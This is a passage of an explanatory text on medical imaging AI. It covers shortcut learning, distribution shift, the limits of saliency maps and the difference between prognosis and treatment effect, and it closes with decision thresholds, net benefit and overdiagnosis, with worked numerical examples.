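The formula for choosing a threshold from the harm of each error leads to the same conclusion. The alternative to recalling a woman is sending her home with a possible cancer, so a programme can sensibly recall her when the probability of cancer is a few per cent. The alternative to operating without a biopsy is only waiting for the biopsy result, usually for a few days. If an unnecessary operation is 50 times as bad as that delay, operating at once makes sense only when the probability of cancer is above 50/51, or about 98%, whereas a woman recalled by the best of these programmes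 has a 30% probability of cancer.

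## How a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason

A model can base its score on image features that are not signs of disease, and sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not show which features it used. Such a model may do very well in testing and then fail at another hospital, or on a kind of patient who was rare in the test set.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

The loss formula contains a label and a score but no information about anatomy, so any cue that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether it is a shadow on the lung or a marker in the corner of the film. A cue like the marker is called a shortcut, and it is often easier to detect than the disease. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) links the problem to "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn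 the easiest rule that fits the training data.

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a pneumonia project. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B, 3% do. A model that can detect only which hospital an image came from minimises its loss by giving every image from A a score of 0.30 and every image from B 0.03. Its average loss is then 0.373, compared with 0.448 for a model that gives every image the overall average of 16.5%. Training therefore pushes the weights towards recognising the hospital, even though this requires no information about the patient's lungs.

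This model's AUC comes from counting pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The 330 ill patients and 1,670 healthy ones form 551,100 such pairs.

- In 300 × 970 = 291,000 pairs, the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B. The model ranks these correctly.
- In 300 × 700 + 30 × 970 = 239,100 pairs, both are from the same hospital. Their scores are equal, which counts as half right.
- In 30 × 700 = 21,000 pairs, the ill patient is from B and the healthy one from A. The model ranks these wrongly.

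AUC = (291,000 + 239,100 / 2) / 551,100 ≈ 0.745

Within either hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. Across both hospitals together, the AUC is about 0.75, which would look like a respectable first result. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because 30% of the patients with a score of 0.30 are ill. The developers would have to analyse each hospital separately to notice it.

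### Pneumonia, moles and COVID-19

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The rates differed partly because most Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software may also have contributed, because at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

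Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same pooled images. But its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 in Indiana, which had contributed no training data.

The model was probably never as good at detecting pneumonia as its score of 0.931 suggests. Its score fell to 0.815 in Indiana, but that was no worse than its results within each of the two training hospitals, and it was higher than the scores of networks trained on only one of them (0.725 and 0.756). The uncertainty is large, however, because Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases.

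A second experiment gives better evidence that a shortcut can also make a model rely less on real signs of disease. Zech's team assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When prevalence was 5% at both hospitals, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The same 39 cases limit this comparison, but the AUCs changed in the direction expected from the two-hospital example.

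A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Almost three-quarters of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. Training at a single hospital does not solve it either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and 41.1% of the ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency patients. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

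The evidence about skin cancer is more direct because the researchers changed the cue without changing the disease. Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a model approved as a medical device in Europe on images of 130 lesions without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out. The ink raised the model's melanoma scores. Specificity fell from about 84% to 46%, meaning the model flagged more than half of the harmless moles as melanoma, and recovered fully when the ink was cropped out. The likely explanation is that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images.

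The most extreme version arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers in a hurry took X-rays of infected patients from new collections and X-rays of uninfected people from older ones. The source of an image therefore predicted the label almost perfectly. In the arithmetic above, a model that recognises only the source would have an AUC of 1 if the prevalences were 100% and 0%. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, rebuilt such a system and found an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources but only about 0.7 on images from other hospitals. The system relied partly on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders.

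### Hidden subgroups, underspecification and distribution shift

Three other faults often occur together with shortcuts, and each calls for a different check.

A model can do well on average and still do badly on one group of patients. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, and many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" were taken after treatment. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, report that this model's AUC was 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one.

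The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis. In the test set that Pedersen's team used, 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images show a drain. A model that caught 95% of those cases and 50% of the rest would have an overall sensitivity of 79%. In an emergency department, where hardly anyone has a drain yet, its sensitivity would be about 50%. The hidden subgroup here arises from a shortcut, but a model may also do badly on a rare tumour type because the training data contained few examples.

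D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described another problem, which they called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many different settings of a network's weights can have nearly the same loss, and which one training reaches depends on chance. If a drain and the edge of a collapsed lung predict the label equally well in the training images, a model that relies on either one gets the same test result. D'Amour's team trained copies of a retina model that differed only in their random starting point. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A developer therefore can't use an ordinary test set to choose between the copies.

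Distribution shift is a change in the data, such as new patients, new machines or a different period. It can harm even a model that uses no shortcuts, for example when a new machine produces blurrier images. It can also occur within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 model on X-rays collected at one institution up to February 2021. Its AUC was 0.76 on test images from that collection and 0.67 on a second collection that ran until January 2022.

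Moving a model to new data sometimes leaves its ranking of cases almost intact but makes its threshold useless. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, trained models on NIH chest X-rays and applied them, with thresholds set on NIH data, to X-rays from Stanford. One model detected 42.4% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8%, or one of 121, at Stanford, although its AUC for oedema there was still 0.83. The Google mammography system had a milder version of this problem in London, where it recalled far too many women at its old thresholds. Setting new thresholds on local cases can correct this kind of error but cannot repair a ranking that depends on a shortcut.

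### Whether newer models have the same problem

The models in these studies are old, and developers now often start with much larger networks, such as MedCLIP, trained on images and the text of medical reports. Pedersen and colleagues kept MedCLIP's image network fixed and trained 17 small classifiers on the outputs of successive layers to find where information about a disease appears in the network.

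The final classifier for pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.840 on images with a drain and 0.812 on images without one. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the earlier model's 0.17. MedCLIP may depend less on drains, but the labels are too unreliable to show this. Software had marked which of the healthy images contained drains, and three of the five "no drain" images that the researchers checked contained one. These labeling errors would tend to hide a difference between the two groups.

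Pedersen's team see signs of a shortcut in the later layers, where scores for healthy patients with a drain were further from 0.5 than scores for healthy patients without one. That distance does not distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one, so the result is suggestive at best. Their finding of poor calibration is clearer, because the classifiers were overconfident to some degree for every disease and dataset they tried, even where the AUC was above 0.9. One of the public datasets also contained a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

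*Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches. A transformer trained on breast ultrasound images labelled them reliably, but the patches most closely tied to its decision often lay outside the lesion. This is limited evidence of a shortcut. The paper cites work showing that transformers can store information about the whole image in patches unrelated to the object, and tissue next to a tumour can also be informative.

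These studies concern research models and public image collections, so they provide little information about how often commercial products rely on shortcuts. But larger networks still learn by lowering a loss, and relying on a misleading cue still lowers that loss when a larger dataset contains the same association.

### How much the remedies recover

The simplest remedy is to rebalance the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In the two-hospital example, developers would train the network more often on ill patients from B and healthy patients from A, until both hospitals had the same share of ill patients.

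*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares rebalancing with methods that separate features inside the network. The networks reduce each image to four numbers, two reserved for the disease and two for the shortcut. Training penalizes statistical dependence between the two pairs, which should leave no information about the shortcut in the disease pair. Adversarial training, an alternative, adds a second classifier that predicts the shortcut, and adjusts the network until those predictions fail.

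One test trained a model on chest X-rays in which 95% of the patients were either men with fluid around the lungs or women without it, then tested it on patients with the opposite pattern. With ordinary training, the model's AUC was 0.46, meaning it ranked a patient with fluid below one without it slightly more often than above. Another test added an artificial filter effect to eye scans so that the effect correlated with drusen, small deposits under the retina.

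Boland and colleagues tried a different approach. A small "teacher" network learns from a fifth of the data, chosen to be free of the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the remaining, contaminated data, with a penalty whenever its predictions differ from the teacher's, at the intermediate layers as well as at the end. The researchers measured the gap in sensitivity, ideally 0, between images in which the shortcut pointed to the right answer and images in which it pointed to the wrong one.

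The table gives results for training data in which the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The last column shows the best AUC on test images where the shortcut was unrelated to the disease. For the teacher, it instead shows the gap after training on clean data.

| Remedy | Test | Measure | Ordinary training | With remedy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Fluid around lungs, sex reversed | AUC | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
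| Adversarial training | Same | AUC | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Feature separation with rebalancing | Same | AUC | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing | Drusen, filter reversed | AUC | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Feature separation with rebalancing | Same | AUC | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Specialist teacher | Pneumothorax, square added to image | Sensitivity gap | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Specialist teacher | Pneumothorax, noise added to image | Sensitivity gap | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

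On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone recovered nearly all the lost performance. The more elaborate method added eight points on the eye scans but only one on the chest X-rays, well within the variation between training runs. Some versions of feature separation barely helped without rebalancing. The penalty in the table's best method, used by itself, gave an AUC of only 0.49 on the chest X-rays.

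Rebalancing also left more of the shortcut in the network than feature separation did. A simple classifier given only the two numbers reserved for the disease could identify the patient's sex correctly 67% of the time after rebalancing, compared with 54% after feature separation and 85% after ordinary training. That information did little harm in this test, but the model could use it if someone later retrained it on unbalanced data.

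The teacher closed about 92% of the gap between contaminated and clean training when the shortcut was a small square in a fixed place, and about 70% when it was faint noise across the whole image. Such noise resembles the traces that different scanners leave, so the weaker result is more relevant to hospitals.

All these remedies require people to know about the shortcut. Rebalancing and feature separation need every training image to be labelled for it. The teacher method doesn't need those labels for the large dataset, but someone still has to select a clean fifth of the data. That was easy for Boland's team because they had added the squares and the noise themselves. At Mount Sinai, nobody could have selected images without reversed colours until someone had noticed the reversal.

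### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a coloured overlay highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced a model's score. Vendors and researchers often present these maps as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor will distrust a score if the highlighted area is in the wrong place.

Grad-CAM, a common method, is easy to follow for one widely used type of network. The network's last stage divides the image into a coarse grid, 10 by 10 cells in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, and calculates how much each cell contributes to the finding. Before its conversion into a probability, the score is

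score = constant + average contribution of the cells

Grad-CAM displays the positive contributions to a score, so its map shows where the evidence for that score lies. The map is made from the same numbers that produced the score, so it can't serve as an independent check on it.

Chapagai's team tested whether these maps can reveal individual errors after a model moves to a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each, on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they divided the share of the map's highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means the highlighting is no more concentrated on the chest than it would be by chance.

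The convolutional network's maps looked plausible almost all the time, including when the network was wrong. The typical plausibility value was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false positive calls. Its AUC for separating the two was no better than chance at the NIH (0.484) and Stanford (0.487), and 0.618 in Hanoi. The distance of the score from the threshold, which requires no map, did better at all three sites (0.646, 0.607 and 0.685). Adding the map to a confidence-based error detector set up at the NIH never improved it meaningfully. The data rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUC for either network at any site.

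The addition made the detector worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, positive calls with highly concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often than others of similar confidence, so the detector learned to rate them as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, calls with concentrated maps were more often right. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of this reversal came from a different mix of findings rather than a change in how the maps behaved for any one disease.

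Wrong calls understandably look plausible, because a false positive with a high score usually results from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map correctly highlights it. The test could also fail to detect a model that relies on a chest drain, because the drain lies largely within the chest and the map would look reassuring by this measure. A radiologist might recognise the drain under the highlighting, but the study did not include radiologists reading the maps, and the maps would have been rather inaccurate. On Stanford images for which radiologists had outlined the disease, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a point chosen by another radiologist.

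Maps are more useful for auditing a model than for checking a single patient. Zech and colleagues found the metal token by looking at maps from a network trained to recognise hospitals. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of inspection into a statistical test. The test ranks image regions by importance, averaged over a dataset, for three models: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex. If the audited model's ranking is more similar to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's is, the audited model is probably relying on sex. The test works even for cues that people can't see, but auditors have to suspect the right cue.

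### Doctors' cues and tests at other hospitals

Doctors also rely on misleading cues. In *Context Bias*, Egglin and Feinstein (1996) mixed the same images of lung arteries into two batches, one with many blood clots and one with few. Radiologists were more likely to report a clot when the surrounding cases were mostly positive, which is similar to a model basing its score on which hospital an image came from.

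Using context can be reasonable. A dermatologist who sees ink around a mole can reasonably infer that a colleague found it suspicious. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai, and a sound estimate for a patient there should reflect that. But the model's score combines the context with the evidence from the image and doesn't show how much each contributed. A doctor who treats the score as evidence from the image alone, and then adjusts for the high rate of pneumonia on her ward, counts that rate twice. A doctor in a clinic that marks every mole can also recognise the ink and disregard it, which the model tested by Winkler's team had no way to do.

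The other difference is that a model's errors are repeated everywhere it is used. Doctors have different bad habits, so a second reader may catch what the first one missed. A second copy of the same model makes the same error as the first, and so does the copy at every other hospital that bought it. A patient still has reason to prefer a model that occasionally relies on a shortcut to a doctor who makes more mistakes overall, but it is hard to count those mistakes in the right patients.

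Developers usually respond by testing a model at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The model that recognises only hospital A and hospital B would fail this test, with an AUC of about 0.5 at a third hospital. A good result shows that a model's accuracy does not depend on cues found only at the training hospitals.

Good performance at other hospitals does not show that a model relies on signs of the disease. Some shortcuts work everywhere because they come from ordinary medical practice. Zech and colleagues cite chest drains and portable X-ray machines, which staff use for the sickest patients. A pneumothorax model that detects drains, which are used to treat the condition, could pass a test at fifty hospitals and still miss the untreated patients it was bought to find.

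External results can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Across the same ten findings, the convolutional network in Chapagai and colleagues' study had a higher average AUC in Hanoi (0.893) than at the NIH, where it was trained (0.829). A likely reason is that five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

More informative tests vary the cue itself. Researchers can photograph the same moles with and without ink, or report sensitivity separately for patients with and without a drain. These tests need few images, but researchers have to think of the cue first.

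A trial such as MASAI partly avoids this requirement because it measured what radiologists found with the software, regardless of which cues the software relied on. But if a clinic replaces its imaging machines, a shortcut that was harmless during the trial may start to cause errors, so the clinic has to check the model again.

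## Why finding a disease does not settle how to treat it

Suppose a model flags a tumour because of real signs of cancer, and a biopsy confirms it. The doctor now knows what the patient has, but she still needs to know how the patient is likely to fare and how much each treatment would change that. A model can be excellent at detecting cancer, and even at forecasting its course, without providing any information about how treatment would change that course.

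### Risk and treatment effect

A prognostic score estimates how a patient will fare, for example the probability that a cancer will return within ten years. A treatment effect is the change in that probability due to a treatment. For a patient with features x, such as age, tumour size and the appearance of the tissue,

effect(x) = (risk without treatment, given x) − (risk with treatment, given x)

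In an invented example, two women have had surgery for breast cancer, and each has a 20% risk of recurrence without further treatment. Chemotherapy would lower the first woman's risk to 14% but leave the second woman's at 20%. It would prevent six recurrences among 100 women like the first, but 100 women like the second would all have the side effects and no fewer recurrences.

Even a perfect score for the risk without treatment would give both women 20%, so a more accurate score would not help the doctor decide how to treat them. The doctor needs a predictive marker, a measurement that shows which patients benefit from treatment. Trial data are needed to show whether image models can provide such markers for chemotherapy.

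*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) formally defines two rules for deciding whom to treat. The first is to treat everyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off, and the second is to treat everyone whose expected treatment effect is above a cut-off. If treatments are unlimited, the second rule gives the best average outcome, but the first is common, especially when a treatment is scarce.

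Treating by risk is often reasonable. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) assumes that most treatments lower risk by about the same proportion whatever the starting risk. A drug that cuts risk by a quarter lowers one patient's risk from 20% to 15% and another's from 4% to 3%, so the patient at higher risk gains more. Doctors use this reasoning when they prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. The reasoning fails for the two women because the treatment lowers risk by 30% for one and not at all for the other, and doctors cannot tell from a prognostic score whether the proportion varies.

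### Why past records do not reveal the effect

No patient's record contains a label for the treatment effect, which is the difference between the patient's outcomes with and without treatment. A record contains at most one of those outcomes. If a woman had chemotherapy and stayed well, her doctors know her outcome with treatment, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Researchers can compare treated patients with untreated ones, but doctors do not choose whom to treat at random. In the invented hospital below, chemotherapy prevents a quarter of recurrences, whether the tumour is aggressive or mild. Doctors give it to most patients with aggressive tumours and few with mild ones.

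| Tumour | Treated patients | Recurrences | Untreated patients | Recurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 255 (25.5%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

In the bottom row, chemotherapy appears to make recurrence more likely. This is confounding, because the aggressiveness of the tumour influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A thousand times as many patients would give the same misleading percentages. Comparing patients with similarly aggressive tumours, as in the first two rows, gives the right answer, but only if somebody recorded how aggressive each tumour was.

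The same thing happens in real prediction models. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), they commonly give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient with the wrong sign, as though the drugs raised the risk they lower. This is probably because the people who take these drugs already have high blood pressure. Also according to the paper, replacing such a coefficient with the drug's true effect can make the model's predictions less accurate. A developer who wants the best forecast under current care therefore has a reason to keep the wrong sign.

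*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains that records are sufficient for comparing treatments only if they contain every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Its example is the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to have surgery and also tend to die sooner, so researchers have to compare patients of the same age. This is enough if age is the only such factor. In practice it is hard to be sure that nothing else is missing, because a surgeon may decide against operating on a man who looks frail without recording his frailty.

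Randomised trials avoid the problem because they assign treatment at random. But a trial mainly estimates an average effect, and splitting it into subgroups soon leaves few patients in each. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of patient, so a trial of 5,000 would have about five of each. Van Amsterdam's team therefore recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each available treatment. Developers can build these from trial data, or from ordinary records if they are willing to defend the assumption about missing factors. They can then check the predictions against trial data.

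### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of good predictions that would have been a bad guide to treatment. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment was cheaper, and it was safer for low-risk patients because hospitals expose people to other infections. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

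The project also tested a system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and so reach a doctor earlier. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide admissions would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

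The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they worried about similar patterns they could not see. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and therefore look like low-risk patients. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that a person could change.

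Two decades later, Caruana's team returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Their model added up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843), and users could inspect or redraw every curve. Asthma again appeared to be protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the team suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

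The case is a good argument for models that people can read, but it also suggests that readers can miss a lot. The doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew that asthma is dangerous, but no one on the original project had noticed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. Even after someone spots a misleading curve, the data do not show how to correct it, because few patients with both asthma and pneumonia stayed at home. A neural network that analyzes X-rays does not have a curve for asthma that people could correct.

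The asthma pattern also differs from the surgical ink that misled the skin cancer model, which researchers could crop out. The pattern would hold at any hospital that treats asthma patients aggressively, so testing the model at other hospitals would probably make it look better. Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC on past patients a little, even though it would make the model safer to use for admissions.

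### When acting on an accurate prediction causes harm

The hospitals in the pneumonia project never acted on the asthma prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when doctors do act on such a prediction, using a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer to relieve symptoms and extend life a little. Because of the side effects, the centre decides to treat only the patients with the best chance of living another six months, and it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

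A hypothetical example shows how the harm can look like success. Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the AUC of tumour growth as a predictor of survival is 0.65. When the centre starts using the model and stops giving radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.75. It rises because the untreated patients now do even worse than before, which makes them easier to tell apart from the others.

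A model can also help patients while its AUC falls. Suppose that, without treatment, 200 of 1,000 high-risk people and 50 of 1,000 low-risk people would have a heart attack. Doctors use a model's risk score to identify the high-risk group and give them a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 100 heart attacks, and the model's AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.59. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful radiotherapy model and might well withdraw the useful heart model.

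Both models become poorly calibrated once doctors use them, although one harms patients and the other helps them. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. The heart model predicted heart attacks in 20% of the high-risk group, but only 10% now have one. Poor calibration after deployment therefore does not show whether a model helps or harms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.

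These proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and doctors who previously treated either everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complex settings to later work. The radiotherapy centre is imaginary, and so is the intensive care unit in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, which denies patients an artificial lung if their predicted survival is below 10%. In that example, recipients of stem-cell transplants fall below the cut-off and never get the machine, so nobody would find out if the technology improved enough to save them.

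It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because researchers seldom check. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) notes that only a small fraction of publications on risk models evaluate the models' effect on patients' outcomes. But doctors do use prognosis this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer exist specifically to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment from these patients may be the right policy, but the accuracy of the score does not show that it is.

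*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes retraining models with less weight on outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This could stop a model from reinforcing its own mistakes, but it would not correct the original mistake, and hospitals would have to record which predictions doctors had acted on.

A trial provides a more direct test. Researchers can randomly give some groups of doctors access to the model, then compare outcomes for all their patients with outcomes for patients whose doctors don't have it. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, made a similar comparison but randomised women instead of doctors, and it measured cancers found rather than survival. A cheaper option is to reuse an ordinary trial of the treatment. If the model recommends radiotherapy for some patients and not for others, researchers can look at how patients fared when their random assignment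 happened to match the recommendation. This shows what the model's recommendations would achieve if doctors followed them exactly. Where doctors already treat strictly by a cut-off, comparing patients just above it with those just below also gives a fairly reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, though only for patients near the cut-off.

### The probability at which treatment is worth its harm

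The rule for recalling women after a mammogram also works for treatment. Pauker and Kassirer set it out in general form in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with leaving them untreated, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is better on average when p · B exceeds (1 − p) · H, so the threshold is

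p* = H / (H + B)

The threshold depends on the harm of an unnecessary procedure (H) and the benefit of a needed one (B). Suppose, on an invented scale, that an unnecessary biopsy does 1 point of harm, through pain and the risk of infection, and that a biopsy that leads to the treatment of a real cancer brings 24 points of benefit. The threshold is 1/(1 + 24), or 4%. If an unnecessary major operation does 40 points of harm and a needed one brings 60 points of benefit, the threshold is 40%. A score of 10% would therefore justify the biopsy but not the operation.

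The 40% threshold applies only if no further test, such as a biopsy, is available. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for cases where a test exists. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

B depends on the treatment effect, which is easy to overlook in the short formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a longer version. Let m be the risk of serious harm from the disease if nobody treats it, r the proportion by which treatment lowers that risk, h the risk of serious harm from the treatment itself, and w the weight a patient gives to harm from treatment relative to harm from the disease. A patient with the disease gains r · m from treatment and loses w · h. A patient without it just loses w · h. Substituting these into the formula gives

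p* = (w · h) / (r · m)

Suppose a disease seriously harms 30% of untreated patients, treatment prevents a third of that harm, and the treatment seriously harms 2% of those who receive it. If the patient regards the two kinds of harm as equally bad, treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 2/10, or 20%. If the treatment prevents only a thirtieth of the harm, because this kind of tumour hardly responds to it, the threshold becomes 2/1, or 200%. No probability is that high, so the patient should refuse the treatment even if the diagnosis is certain. The result is the same if the treatment prevents a third of the harm but the tumour seriously harms only 3% of untreated patients.

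According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the threshold model much because its answers have seemed implausibly far from the thresholds they use in practice. One explanation the paper offers is that earlier versions left out w, and another is that people often apply the formula to the wrong question. When a patient has a definite diagnosis, such as a woman whose surgeon has already removed a tumour, the probability of disease is no longer in doubt. The decision then depends on whether r · m, the reduction in her risk of recurrence, exceeds w · h. In the earlier example, that reduction is 6 points for one woman and zero for the other.

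### Net benefit

The threshold also provides a way to compare diagnostic models by their consequences. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced the method because the usual measures of accuracy do not take the consequences of errors into account. At the threshold p*, the ratio of H to B equals p*/(1 − p*). If each true positive counts as 1, each false positive should therefore count as −p*/(1 − p*). For n patients,

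net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) · p*/(1 − p*)

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 10% would imply that he considers it nine times as bad.

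The next table applies both weights to 1,000 men with a suspicious blood test, of whom 250 have cancer. The two tests and all the counts are invented.

| Policy | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit at a 20% threshold | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biopsy everyone | 250 | 750 | 0.063 | 0.167 |
| Follow test A | 225 | 400 | 0.125 | 0.181 |
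| Follow test B | 175 | 150 | 0.138 | 0.158 |

A net benefit of 0.125 is equivalent to finding 125 cancers per 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Test B is the better choice for men with a threshold of 20%. At a threshold of 10%, it is worse than both test A and giving everyone a biopsy, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the horizontal axis "preference", because the threshold depends on what a patient or doctor cares about. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) considers 32 performance measures and recommends reporting a measure such as net benefit alongside the AUC and a check of calibration.

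Net benefit guides decisions better than sensitivity and specificity do, but it gives every true positive the same value. In the table, a cancer that would have killed a man within five years and one that would never have harmed him each count as 1.

### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, happens because some tumours grow extremely slowly and some patients die of something else first. In such a case, the model correctly flagged the image and the pathologist correctly identified the tissue as cancer. But the tumour would never have harmed the patient, so surgery, drugs or radiotherapy could only make her worse off.

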